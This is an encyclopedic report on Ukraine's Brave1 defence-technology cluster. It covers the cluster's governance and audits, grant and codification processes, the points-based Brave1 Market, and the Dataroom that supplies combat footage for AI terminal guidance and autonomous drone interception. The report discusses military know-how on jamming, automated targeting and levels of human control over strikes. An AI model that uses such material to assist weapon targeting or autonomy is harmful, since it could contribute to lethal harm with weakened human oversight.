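# Brave1: Ukraine's defence-technology cluster and its work on drones and military AI

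## What Brave1 is, who runs it and how large it has become

Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster. It connects weapons developers with the armed forces, ministries and investors to get new equipment, especially drones, from an idea to the front line quickly. Six state bodies launched it on 26 April 2023, fourteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion began: the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the Ministry of Defence, the Ministry of Strategic Industries, the Ministry of Economy, the General Staff of the Armed Forces, and the National Security and Defence Council. It started with UAH 100 million, about $2.7 million at the time.

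### Why Ukraine set it up

Before the war the Ministry of Digital Transformation was best known for putting public services online. After the invasion it also took on coordinating defence innovation. Its early projects, according to ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025), included Starlink satellite links for Ukraine and the Army of Drones, which grew into a broad programme for unmanned systems. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who became Brave1's chief executive in the summer of 2025, describes the Army of Drones as the prototype from which Brave1 grew in a January 2026 interview with dev.ua, *We've made a huge leap. But there's still room to jump*.

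The war had created an urgent need for drones, and many small firms and individual inventors were trying to meet it, but they had no obvious route to the army. Hrytseniuk recalls that volunteers and charities bought many good products that the state did not purchase centrally, so some manufacturers ran at 10 to 20 per cent of capacity. When Brave1 announced an online marketplace around its second anniversary, it said soldiers often did not know about technology already on sale that could help them. These are the organisers' own accounts, and Hrytseniuk's capacity figure describes the worst cases rather than an average. The founders responded by creating a single point of entry, aiming to turn a prototype into a usable weapon within weeks instead of months or years.

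Brave1 looks for areas of technology that are "empty", in Hrytseniuk's word, and steers companies and grants there. It lowers an area's priority once enough working products exist. FPV drones, which a pilot flies through a live camera feed, and ground robots for carrying supplies have already left the top priorities. The companies are private because Ukrainian rules bar the state from giving grants to military units for their own inventions.

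Developers who come to Brave1 go through a series of official steps. The size of a grant depends on the product's technology readiness level, a scale from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a product proven in use. Codification gives the product a military stock number so that the armed forces can buy and use it. Units order equipment through Brave1 Market, an online catalogue, and can pay with electronic points earned for verified hits and other missions.

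Hrytseniuk named two aims for 2026, and both depend heavily on software. One is to close the sky to Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers, partly by using interceptor drones that destroy other drones in flight. The other is to hit more targets without needing one person for every drone. Terminal guidance helps with the second aim by steering a drone through the last part of its flight, often after an operator has picked the target. Swarming reduces the need for operators further, because several drones coordinate with each other under one operator or none. Definitions of an autonomous weapon differ, but the term usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Companies need combat footage to build such software, and since January 2026 vetted firms have had access to it through the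 Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform that runs on Palantir software.

### Who controls it

Iryna Zabolotna, Brave1's chief operating officer, said in an August 2026 television interview, 24 Канал's *Ми вже думаємо про наше майбутнє і про закінчення війни* (2026), that the cluster answers to the Ministry of Digital Transformation and works very closely with the Ministry of Defence. Besides running grants and competitions, Brave1 helps ministries write regulations. Hrytseniuk counts more than 30 legal changes that began with Brave1.

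Brave1's own legal position is much less clear. Ukraine's state auditor, the Accounting Chamber (Рахункова палата), examined the scheme for 2024 and the first half of 2025. It reported in *Розвиток інновацій та технологій для потреб оборони під час воєнного стану* (2025) that no legal act defined the term "Brave1" or its limits. The contracts and money run through a separate state body, the Innovation Development Fund, which the Digital ministry manages. Legally, Brave1 looked more like the name of a programme than an institution. The auditors also noted that the ministry leading Ukraine's defence innovation did not formally belong to the defence sector.

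The Fund has since put a definition of Brave1 on its website, according to the auditor's follow-up, Рахункова палата's *Доповнення до інформаційного повідомлення* (2026). This definition is not statutory. In May 2026, parliament had two rival bills on defence innovation before it, according to an opinion from its research office, Головне науково-експертне управління Апарату Верховної Ради України's *Висновок на проект Закону України «Про оборонну інноваційну діяльність»* (2026). The second bill is intended to create a national defence innovation system with its own legal and economic basis.

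The Fund's supervisory board decides on grants. Hrytseniuk says the board has both state representatives and independent members, and he puts the number of founding institutions at eight, while the usual list has six. The auditors complained that the board could set aside its own scoring criteria and refuse an applicant without giving a reason. The Fund changed some of this in February 2026. In one of its grant competitions, the board must now justify in its minutes any decision to reject a project that scored higher than others. Under the main grant programme, members receive the papers at least four working days before a meeting, and the Fund keeps recordings of applicants' pitches for three years. By May, the Fund had carried out seven of the auditors' eight recommendations to it, and the ministry had completed one of three.

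Ownership of the whole operation could move to the Ministry of Defence, which on 5 March 2026 asked to take over the Fund. The Digital ministry agreed on 24 March, and new rules were then to transfer its powers over defence innovation to the Ministry of Defence by 1 July. Zabolotna's answer in August suggests that the transfer had still not happened. Міністерство цифрової трансформації України's *Про затвердження паспорта бюджетної програми* also places the Fund's 2026 budget line with the Digital ministry, but it sets the budget for the whole year and would not show a later move.

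Before taking the job, Hrytseniuk worked in IT for more than 20 years, mostly in banking, and joined the Digital ministry in 2023. He was still chief executive in January 2026, when he told dev.ua, just after the minister behind Brave1 changed jobs, that he had no plans to move himself.

### Fedorov's dismissal

That minister was Mykhailo Fedorov, who had run the Digital ministry since August 2019 and whom Hrytseniuk credits with initiating Brave1. On 14 January 2026 parliament made him minister of defence. Hrytseniuk expected this to speed up reform at the Defence Ministry but not to change Brave1 institutionally. The request to take over the Fund came seven weeks after his appointment. If it had succeeded at once, the money behind Brave1 would have moved to Fedorov's new ministry.

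Fedorov held the defence post for six months. Parliament dismissed the entire government on 14 July, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy removed him from the post on 15 July. Press reports linked the decision to his conflict with Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief. Protests broke out in Kyiv and other cities on 16 July. Rostislav Khotyn and Eckel explained in *'What A Nightmare'* that, for many Ukrainians, Fedorov's enthusiasm for drones had stood for a break with old military thinking and with shady business interests. His removal therefore also looked like a threat to the technology policy.

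Fedorov encouraged that reading in LB.ua's *Федоров* (2026), published on 16 July, where he warned that it was important to watch what happened to the Digital ministry and Brave1, and complained that nobody had discussed the ministry's future with him. The nomination for digital minister suggests otherwise. The new prime minister proposed Oksana Ferchuk, who had been a deputy defence minister for digitalisation, so the candidate to oversee Brave1 came from Fedorov's own circle.

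Zelenskyy then replaced Syrskyi with Mykhailo Drapatyi and offered Fedorov several posts, including deputy prime minister for military innovation. Fedorov said publicly that he would accept only his old job. Parliament gave that job to Yevhenii Khmara on 19 August. Nine days later, Fedorov agreed to advise Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, according to *Ukraine dismissed its defense minister in July* (Mukhina, 2026).

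The best evidence against a purge comes from Tetiana Nikolaenko, deputy head of the Defence Ministry's Public Anti-corruption Council, who told Radio NV on 28 September that "in this case, only the minister himself left" (NV, *Defense ministry operations remain steady as Fedorov’s team stays on*, 2026). She named two members of the procurement team who had stayed, Mstyslav Banik and Artem Romaniukov, and said Romaniukov had carried his approach over to the Defence Procurement Agency. Her remarks are good evidence about procurement at the Defence Ministry, but only indirect evidence about Brave1, which answers to a different ministry.

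Some in the industry wanted Brave1 to become more powerful, on the model of DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. In РБК-Україна's *Чи стане Brave1 українською DARPA та чи буде зброя на фронті* (2026), an interview from 20 August, Ihor Fedirko, the head of Ukraine's arms makers' council, called Brave1 the best thing to have happened in Ukrainian defence technology and a possible first step towards a Ukrainian DARPA. This is one man's opinion, and the interview gives no sign of a government plan. Fedirko was also disappointed. The Defence Ministry and the General Staff needed a body to collect knowledge and data from the front, and he had assumed it would be Brave1. They set up separate "competence centres" instead, and he complained that these still had no appointed heads by August. A Ukrainian DARPA would presumably be more involved in such decisions than Brave1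 was, and it would need a firmer legal basis than a definition on a website.

Brave1 has kept working since July. In September Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн* (2026) reported that it had awarded UAH 6.2 billion in more than 1,000 grants since 2023. In November it opened a portal for investors, which Кабінет Міністрів України's *Мінцифри*, on the government's website, presented as a Digital ministry project. There is little sign here of the feared reversal. But launches and grant totals would not reveal a quieter loss of influence over military policy, so it is still unclear how much the dismissal hurt Brave1.

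### What the counts measure

By early 2024, more than 1,000 companies were using Brave1, including finance firms as well as designers and manufacturers. At the end of December 2025, ArmyInform reported more than 2,350 developers and nearly 4,900 registered developments. For August 2026, Zabolotna reported more than 2,500 companies and more than 5,000 types of development.

Growth appears to have slowed, from roughly 60 new companies a month in the first interval to about 20 in the second. This is weak evidence, because the totals are rounded and the earliest one covers a wider group. But it fits a doubt raised by Zabolotna's interviewer, who suggested that after more than four years of full-scale war, perhaps everyone who wanted to develop weapons was already doing so. Zabolotna replied that new companies were still joining.

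ArmyInform does not define "registered", but it seems to mean that a developer has entered a product in Brave1's system. That is easier than winning approval or a grant. In November 2023, Brave1 had approved 420 of its 780 applications and given grants to 84. A register of 5,000 developments could therefore include sketches, abandoned prototypes and many rival versions of the same device, alongside weapons in daily use.

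Narrower counts are far smaller. Between January 2024 and June 2025 the Fund financed 437 contracts under the Brave1 grant programme. Hrytseniuk reported in January 2026 that more than 100 firms that had once received grants were now successful and well-known businesses, according to Brave1's own informal "inventory". The headline totals do not include the figures that would matter most: how many of the 5,000 developments have military stock numbers, how many the army has ordered and how many it still uses.

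The audit of the grant programme was less favourable than the ministry's account of it. ArmyInform, relaying Fedorov's account, reported that the programme had "proven its effectiveness". The Accounting Chamber (Рахункова палата) did find that some of the developments the Fund paid for, including drones, ground robots, acoustic sensors and jamming equipment, had passed codification and reached combat. But it also found that the ministry and the Fund had set no clear targets for results and had no full system for grant recipients to report whether the army had adopted their inventions. The Fund's budget indicators tracked how much money it had received and what share of projects it had financed. On the planned measures of output and quality, it reached between 25 and 85 per cent of its targets. The auditors therefore confirmed that the programme had produced useful weapons, but could not establish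 how many or at what cost.

In May 2026 the Fund made monitoring compulsory after a grant ends, with indicators for the start of production, expansion and use in defence. It has also set up an electronic catalogue to track each development over time. If the Fund publishes the results, they will be more informative than further growth in the number of registrations.

### Foreign governments, companies and investors

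Foreign participation grew quickly on paper in 2026. In June the Ukrainian government approved a common set of rules, Brave International, for developing military technology with partner countries. *Украина запускает новые правила для разработки оружия с партнерами*, *Украина запускает новые правила для разработки оружия с партнерами*

A news report on the announcement by the then prime minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, lists the programmes that the rules cover: UNITE–Brave NATO, Brave Norway, Brave France, Brave Germany and Brave Lithuania. Ukraine and each partner pay equal shares into a joint grant fund. Foreign developers can compete alongside Ukrainian ones, and every product must go through Test in Ukraine, Brave1's scheme for testing foreign equipment. The legal text appears to be resolution 829 of 24 June (Кабінет Міністрів України, *Зміни, що вносяться до постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*,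 2026), which adds procedures for grants with foreign financing and for tests of foreign technology.

Svyrydenko put the budget of the first programmes at more than €100 million. Approving the rules only cleared the way for joint competitions, so this was planned spending at that stage, although the headline of Delo.ua's *Україна запускає Brave International* described the money as "already raised". If the sum includes Ukraine's equal share, the foreign half is little more than €50 million. The NATO programme, which held its first competition in 2026, brings together companies from Ukraine and NATO countries, mainly to work on defences against drones. Ukraine and the European Commission launched a separate initiative, BraveTech EU, in Rome in July 2025 (UNITED24 Media, 2025).

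Large manufacturers have joined Brave1 through the Brave Prime scheme. Brave1 had worked mostly with small and medium-sized firms, and its organisers worried about missing the knowledge of large contractors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*. The first two signatories were Airbus and the Swedish company Saab. Airbus (2026) describes the document it signed in Kyiv on 1 July as a memorandum of understanding and as Brave1's first industrial strategic partnership with a Western company. It provides for joint task forces, on subjects from early research to the modernisation of equipment already in service, and for trials of Airbus technology through Test in Ukraine. A memorandum of this kind normally records an intention to cooperate and is neither an order nor an investment. Brave1 has similar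 memoranda with the Dutch research organisation TNO and eight Ukrainian universities, and Hrytseniuk says that Brave1 uses them to find specialists when a developer gets stuck.

Much of this activity takes place at forums. Brave1 presented itself at Kyiv's first International Forum of Defence Industries in September 2023, which drew 252 companies from 30 countries. Its own events include Defense Tech Era, where the Digital ministry introduced Brave1 Market, and Brave1 Advantage, where the Airbus and Saab agreements were made. In November 2026 Ukraine showed Brave1 Market, Test in Ukraine and the NATO programme at NATO Edge 26, according to Урядовий кур’єр's *Успішно перетворювати технології на військові спроможності* (2026).

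Private capital is the hardest part to measure. Fedorov announced a venture fund for defence companies, according to Finance.ua's *Федоров анонсував створення венчурного фонду для оборонних компаній*, but the announcement does not establish how much the fund has raised or invested. The portal that Brave1 opened in November 2026 is more like a noticeboard, where manufacturers create a profile, describe their products and state how much investment they want, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 запускає інвестиційну платформу для інвесторів та виробників озброєння* (2026). Adding up those requests would show how much investment Ukrainian arms makers want, which may be very different from how much they receive.

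## From grant to front-line order: funding, trials, codification and Brave1 Market

Interceptor drones have gone through every stage from military need to front-line order. When the first models appeared in 2024, crews used them against reconnaissance drones and only later against Shaheds, Hrytseniuk told dev.ua. Brave1 has coordinated the programme since then, advising manufacturers, organising tests and crew training, and working on radars and the software that links them to the drones.

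By January 2026 more than 20 companies were making interceptors, and Ukraine had produced 100,000 in a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The Council reports a mission success rate above 60 per cent but does not define success. It also says that downing a Shahed with an interceptor costs less than 4 per cent of what it costs with a Western air-defence missile. A later report, UNN's *Ukrainian drones can down "Shaheds" even from New York*, puts output at more than 2,000 a day, about seven times the 2025 average.

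These are national totals, so they do not measure what Brave1's grants achieved. The Octopus interceptor, for example, came from the military itself, and Ukraine's Defence Ministry now licenses it to manufacturers, according to the ministry's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*.

### From request to contract

Under the main grant programme, a firm applies with its own product. Military experts assess it, and the supervisory board of the Innovation Development Fund decides. According to the Accounting Chamber's follow-up, the published summary of the expert assessment covers scientific novelty, technical level and the readiness of both the project and its developer. In a contest, state bodies ask the Fund for a particular kind of weapon, and firms compete to meet a specification.

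About half of grant applications fail at this stage. In 2024 the Fund approved 337 of the 649 it received, according to Міністерство цифрової трансформації України's *Звіт про виконання паспорта бюджетної програми на 2024 рік*. The proportion had been similar in Brave1's first months. By the end of 2024, 286 of the approved applications had become contracts, two developers had withdrawn and 49 contracts were still unsigned. The ministry blamed the unsigned contracts on a cyberattack that shut down state registers on 19 December.

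The same ministry report shows how slowly a contest could start. State bodies sent written requests in May and September 2024, but the board did not move money into contests until 26 September. The only contest that year had six entries. Three won contracts, all for missile weapons, and received half their money in 2024, with the rest due in 2025.

Hackathons make choosing teams much faster. At the second annual Anti-Shahed Drone Hackathon, on 24–25 June, 50 teams presented projects to representatives of the security and defence forces. According to Mind.ua's *Three companies to receive $1 million each for developing Shahed destruction technology*, the three winners were each to receive $1 million to put their technology into practice. They still had to develop and test their systems.

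EU4UA Defence Tech is a €3.3 million grant programme that the European Union funds and Brave1 runs with the Better Regulation Delivery Office. The first round, for high-speed interceptors and radars, took applications from 1 December 2025 to 14 January 2026. Applicants needed a technology readiness level of 5 or 6, which usually means a working prototype short of a finished product. They had to pass a compliance review, a defence assessment and a pitch, according to *EU4UA Defence Tech* (2025) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The selection committee had members from both organisations that run the programme, the Defence Ministry, the General Staff and the EU Defence Innovation Office in Kyiv.

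The committee chose 12 companies, which then had six months to refine and test their devices, according to Militarnyi's *Interceptors & Radar Systems*. The process takes at least seven months from the opening of applications to a tested device, not counting the time spent on selection. That is quick for a new weapon, but much slower than the "weeks" Brave1's founders aspired to.

Missiles take longer still to develop. Russia now sends jet-powered Shaheds, which fly several times faster than the propeller-driven kind, so Brave1 is funding small air-defence missiles as well as faster drones. A contest for such missiles opened in September 2025, offering more than UAH 100 million per project, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 grant program* (2025). A headline on the page of dev.ua's *Does the Accounting Chamber have any complaints* suggests that it drew 18 entries. Hrytseniuk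 told Forbes Ukraine that six companies had received a total of more than UAH 1 billion in the second half of 2025, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones* (2026). Each launch must cost no more than $20,000–25,000, compared with $100,000–150,000 for a jet-powered Shahed. The last contracts date from January 2026 and run for 12 to 18 months, so some results are not due until mid-2027.

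Components are the main bottleneck. Ukraine had at most one supplier for some of them, including rocket fuel and the seeker heads that find the target. Brave1 has given eight grants for rocket fuel alone. It is also backing several designs for the interceptor drones. The engine for an electric impeller costs $500–1,000, compared with $5,000–8,000 for a turbojet. Other teams are building racing quadcopters that exceed 450 km/h, and six companies are working on ways to hit a Shahed head-on.

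At least one grant has produced a weapon that works against fast targets. According to LB.ua, Hrytseniuk told Forbes Ukraine that by mid-August 2026 the military had used a Brave1-funded system to shoot down four Banderols, which are Russian weapons that cross a missile with a drone.

### How the money divides

The main programme offers grants of up to UAH 500,000, 2 million, 4 million or 8 million (about $180,000), depending on how ready the product is and how experts score it. Under rules that The Odessa Journal described, a UAH 4 million grant required an overall score of at least 6 and a readiness score of at least 5, while a UAH 8 million grant required at least 7 overall and 6 for readiness.

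In 2026 Brave1 and the Defence Forces set 53 new priorities in nine areas. They include missile components, swarming systems, radars, underwater drones, laser weapons and electronic warfare against glide bombs. A special programme linked to BraveTech EU offers up to UAH 8 million for products at any stage of readiness, but recipients are expected to have a working prototype at the end. The programme's list of more than 40 technologies includes hand-launched interceptors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

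By September 2026, Компьютерное Обозрение reported, Brave1 had made the following awards. The averages are calculated from its totals.

| Type of award | Number | Total, UAH million | Average, UAH million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary grants | 977 | 2,300 | 2.4 |
| Special grants for missiles and AI | 20 | 145 | 7.3 |
| Contest awards | 34 | 3,700 | 109 |
| EU4UA Defence Tech | 11 | 81 | 7.4 |
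| All awards | 1,042 | 6,226 | 6.0 |

Contests accounted for only 34 awards, or 3 per cent of the total, but took about 60 per cent of the money. They paid for cruise and ballistic missiles, air-defence missiles, autonomy and explosives. Ordinary grants went mostly to smaller projects, including 215 for aerial drones and 199 for ground robots. Brave1's reputation for backing small drone start-ups therefore fits the number of its grants much better than its spending. A bad decision on one contest award can cost as much as 46 ordinary grants.

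The contest money does not always cover the whole project. Six explosives manufacturers won support for projects worth UAH 944 million, of which the state is paying UAH 620 million. For later in 2026, the Defence Ministry has promised more than UAH 100 million per project in one announcement and more than UAH 100 million in total in another. Past awards make the per-project figure more plausible.

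The EU-funded programme will probably have to cut the size of its grants. It plans to award about 40 grants from a budget of just over UAH 150 million, but at the average grant size so far, the money would run out after little more than 20.

Brave1's grants totalled UAH 6.2 billion, or nearly $140 million, in September 2026, but news reports often give a much lower figure of $50 million. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new grant list reads like map of war* (2026) dates that figure to June 2026. It could exclude contests, since the ordinary grants alone come to about $51 million at the summer's exchange rate, but it is more likely an old total. The same article gives $235 million of orders, which matches the December 2025 figure, and 3,600 registered developments, although Brave1 already had nearly 4,900 by June 2026. In July 2025, RBC-Ukraine put all Brave1 grants at UAH 2.2 billion, or about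 $53 million.

Official totals are also hard to reconcile. The Accounting Chamber counted contest contracts and ordinary grants worth almost UAH 3 billion in the 18 months to June 2025, yet the ministry put all grants from 2023 to the end of 2025 at only UAH 2.6 billion. Payment in instalments may explain the difference, if the auditors counted money promised and the ministry counted money paid.

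### Trials, codification and failure

Brave1 tests products at proving grounds and in combat, and military users can change what it asks developers to build. Hrytseniuk gives an example in РБК-Україна's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*. Pilots were sitting beside their antennas, where an enemy drone could find them, so Brave1 made remote control a priority around mid-2025. By July 2026 it was standard for interceptors, whose pilots can now work from a distant bunker.

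There is less public information about test results. A separate Digital ministry programme for testing robots and unmanned systems spent UAH 873 million in 2025, according to the ministry's report for that year. It recorded six trials, studies and operations, and an 83 per cent success rate for trials, which could mean five successes out of six. The report does not name the products.

Foreign firms can use Test in Ukraine to try out equipment in conditions close to combat. In return for bringing their technology, they get performance data that no peacetime range can provide, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and NATO are funding joint teams* (2026). The scheme offers a trial rather than a purchase, and the article gives no figures for how many foreign products passed or later won Ukrainian orders.

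Codification comes next for a product that the armed forces want to buy in the normal way. An undated count by the government website Digital State UA lists more than 260 codified developments out of more than 3,500 registered, or about one in 13. Many of the others were probably unfinished, so this is not a success rate. Ihor Fedirko, the head of the arms makers' council, argued in Ukrinform's *Simplified product codification procedure will facilitate a boom on the armaments market* (2025) that an easier procedure would help the industry grow.

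Some projects fail after receiving grants. By January 2026, Brave1 had awarded more than 800 grants and sued 11 companies for refunds. Hrytseniuk compared this favourably with venture capital, where one success in ten can cover an investor's losses. The comparison overstates Brave1's success because the lawsuits reflect broken contracts rather than failed products. Hrytseniuk acknowledged that other firms had developed a product but could not expand production, find investors or keep up with competitors. He considers some of this normal because larger manufacturers can absorb the firms' staff and their experience.

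Even a good product may not sell. According to the title of LB.ua's August 2025 interview with the head of the Defence Procurement Agency, *Arsen Zhumadilov* (2025), Ukraine could fund only half of its drone production capacity. Grants cannot solve that problem, and they may even intensify competition for orders by making more products available.

The auditors also found weaknesses in how the Fund handled the money. It signed 329 grant contracts, worth UAH 507 million, before the programme's rules formally set out its goals and priorities in February 2025. Some developers could also split the cost of one item between several applications, which the Fund banned in March 2026. Since May, new contracts have required grant recipients to pay taxes and create jobs in proportion to the grant, with a fine of 10 per cent of the grant if they do not. Banks now check spending before a payment goes through.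 These rules protect public money better, but they also add obligations for small firms that have little to do with whether their technology works.

### Ordering on Brave1 Market

Brave1 Market opened in April 2025 as a catalogue where units could find products and contact manufacturers. Since 1 August 2025, units have also been able to exchange electronic points for products in the catalogue. They earn points for verified enemy hits, reconnaissance, logistics, evacuating the wounded and other missions, according to Censor.net's *Brave1 launches new grant programme for Ukrainian component manufacturers*.

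Neither Censor.net nor Delo.ua's *За рік роботи маркетплейсу Brave1 Market військові замовили зброї* explains who verifies a hit or what evidence they require. This gap matters because units have a reason to claim as much as they can.

Delivery takes about seven days on average for goods in stock. Hrytseniuk says other orders can take weeks or months, but that the old system always took several months. Companies must pass checks by Brave1 and by banks before they can sell, and the Defence Procurement Agency checks them again when it signs a supply contract. The security service gets involved when a case needs closer inspection.

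In the summer of 2026 the Market also began to accept units' own money. This made possible, in August, a new kind of order that suits interceptors well. A unit describes the drone it needs, choosing from more than 17 characteristics such as the radio link, camera, payload and flight time, and adds a quantity and deadline. The system sends the request to possible suppliers. The unit sees the offers without the suppliers' names, and if several match exactly, an automatic auction picks the cheapest. The unit then signs a contract directly with the manufacturer. It must give a reason if it decides not to buy, and either side can complain about the other.

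This service covers FPV attack drones and fixed-wing interceptors, including ones without a military stock number, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 Market дозволив військовим замовляти дрони "під себе"* (2026). Some interceptors therefore no longer need codification before units can order them, but a unit that wants to use its points must still choose from the regular catalogue.

Orders have grown quickly, from UAH 8.5 billion for 148,000 items in early December 2025 to UAH 10 billion by 24 December. In July 2026 Hrytseniuk reported more than UAH 35 billion of drone sales in a year, with about UAH 5 billion a month in points since the spring. In August the Defence Ministry put the total at $1 billion, or almost UAH 45 billion, for more than 400 units and about 500,000 items. The average price per item rose from about UAH 57,000 to UAH 90,000, which suggests units are buying more expensive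 equipment. The UAH 90,000 average may be too high if it includes the cost of orders not yet delivered.

At UAH 5 billion a month, units spend more in points every two months than Brave1 has awarded in grants since 2023. The Market is still only a small part of military buying. In the first half of 2026, the Defence Procurement Agency signed drone contracts worth UAH 333.6 billion, more than ten times what units would spend in points over six months at that rate.

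The Agency also runs its own marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, which people easily confuse with Brave1 Market. Units there spend a budget instead of points, and the Agency does the paperwork. The General Staff decides how to divide the money between brigades, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence scales up DOT-Chain Defence marketplace*. The system started with 12 brigades in July 2025 and had grown to more than 500 units by October 2026, when LB.ua reported that over a million items had passed through it in its first year. Drones made up 84 per cent of orders. The Defence Ministry is now moving purchases to tenders decided mainly on lowest price, which could leave units with less choice.

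### The argument over points

Supporters of the points system believe that the people who use a weapon should choose it. Hrytseniuk contrasts this with a system in which an official in Kyiv decides and soldiers receive something late and not quite what they expected. Manufacturers also learn quickly whether units want their product. Hrytseniuk says that the two marketplaces have caused output to soar at some good firms without central orders. In *A Brave1 for NATO*, published by Encompass in November 2026, Noah Greene argues for copying the idea and notes that the value of each kind of target changes from week to week. Commanders can use these changes to redirect effort without writing new orders for every unit.

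But units may then pursue whatever earns the most points, even when another task would help more. The scheme has already had this problem, because at first it gave no points for laying mines. Hrytseniuk says that soldiers complained and the rules changed, as they later did for artillery and for supply missions by ground robots. He compares the scheme to a car that replaced a bicycle, imperfect but still a big improvement. The changes show that the organisers listen to criticism, but units may neglect a missing task until someone notices the gap.

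Rivalry between units is harder to fix. Hrytseniuk's interviewer at dev.ua said units chasing points had stopped sharing information. A crew that passes on a target may lose the points for it to another unit. Points for reconnaissance should help, as long as the unit that finds a target gets credit when another unit hits it.

Points can also widen the gap between strong and weak units. A unit with skilled pilots and plenty of drones scores more hits and can then buy more drones. That may be the best use of scarce equipment if the score reflects skill, but the score also depends on how many targets appear in a unit's sector. DOT-Chain Defence and ordinary central supplies reduce this effect, since units do not have to earn those with hits.

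The moral objection is that the state rewards soldiers for killing. Units also earn points for evacuating the wounded and carrying supplies, so the scheme is broader than a bounty system, but it still rewards kills. Defenders can reply that armies have always judged units partly by the enemy losses they cause, and that the reward is equipment for the unit rather than cash for a soldier. Large order totals cannot be used to settle any of these disputes, because units would be just as eager to spend their points if the scheme were distorting their priorities.

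## The Dataroom and AI guidance for drones

An ordinary attack drone or interceptor needs a pilot to steer it by video feed until impact. Jamming often cuts the pilot off before then, and Russia launches so many Shaheds that Ukraine would struggle to find a pilot for each interceptor. Ukrainian developers are therefore working on software that can take over part of the flight, and the Brave1 Dataroom supplies the footage to train it.

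### Why pilots need help

Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Drone operators told her that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, or 30 to 50 per cent with very skilled pilots. Russian jammers around valuable equipment tend to break the radio link during the final approach, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings also block the signal, the video can lag by two or three seconds, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes bring down Ukrainian drones. Terminal guidance avoids many of these problems because the drone can lock on to its target from outside the jammed area and then fly to it without a radio link.

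The difficulty with Shaheds is their number. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said in January 2026 that Russia could make more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000 (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). In May, Fedorov said launches were growing by 35 per cent a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. That pace could not last long, since it would mean about 37 times as many launches after a year, but even much slower growth would outpace pilot training.

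The targets are also getting harder to catch. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, jet-powered versions now reach 500–600 km/h, and Russian manufacturers have begun fitting attack drones with jammers. At 500 km/h a drone covers about 140 metres a second, which leaves a human pilot very little time to correct a mistake.

### Who decides what during an interception

The table shows what a person does at each of the five steps of an interception under three levels of automation. Real systems often use different levels for different steps.

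| Step | Manual control | Operator-selected terminal guidance | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The crew gets a warning, often from radar, and looks for the target on video | The same | Software finds the target in sensor data |
| Classify | The pilot decides whether it is a Shahed | The operator decides, sometimes with a suggestion from software | Software decides |
| Track | The pilot keeps it in view | The operator follows it until lock-on, then software takes over | Software follows it |
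| Close in | The pilot steers all the way | The pilot flies to within sight of the target, then hands over | Software steers |
| Strike | The pilot hits the target or turns away | The operator approves the strike at lock-on and can cancel only while the link works | Nobody approves the individual target; people set the area and rules beforehand |

With more automation, people make the final decision about an attack earlier. A pilot with a working link can redirect the drone until the last second. With terminal guidance, the pilot decides at lock-on, and if jamming then cuts the link, nobody can call the drone back. Under full automation, people make their last decision before they know which particular object the drone will attack.

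The most advanced interceptor that Brave1 has publicised, made by cluster member MaXon Systems, falls between the second and third columns. Radar tracks the Shahed, and the operator selects it on a screen and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to the area without a pilot, and its onboard software recognises the Shahed, locks on and strikes. The operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media, though this presumably requires a working link to the interceptor.

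The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* states that this technology automates 95 per cent of the interception cycle. The ministry does not explain how it calculated this figure, which is easy to mistake for a success rate. The operator still chooses the target, so the remaining 5 per cent greatly understates how much the person decides. The software also has an important task, which is to identify the object in the drone's camera view that matches the mark the operator picked on a radar display.

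The same levels apply to a group of drones. Under manual control, each drone has its own pilot. In a partly automated swarm, one operator could choose the targets while the drones divide up the routes and avoid each other. A fully automated swarm would also divide up the targets, and a person would only set the mission. Bondar found in early 2025 that Ukraine had run small experiments but had not fielded true swarms, in which drones communicate, make decisions and adapt together. Brave1 made swarming a grant priority for 2026, which shows demand but not that such a swarm is in service.

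### The Brave1 Dataroom

To recognise a Shahed, a model needs many pictures of Shaheds, preferably taken at the distances and in the light that an interceptor will encounter. A small company cannot easily collect them. The Dataroom has given companies a shared library since January 2026. Brave1 runs the project with the Defence Ministry, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and the US software company Palantir, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*.

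The library began with ordinary video and thermal images of aerial targets, which soldiers had recorded in the field. Thermal cameras register heat, so they can show a drone at night. By June the material covered several types of target in different weather, at different times of day and through different sensors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Variety matters because a model trained only on images of Shaheds against a clear sky may miss one in cloud.

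Companies bring their own models and can train, test and validate them on the platform. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, lists uses from detecting and classifying targets to autonomous interception. Recorded images fairly clearly help with detection and classification. They are less useful for interception because a recording does not change in response to the interceptor's actions, so companies would still need simulations or test flights.

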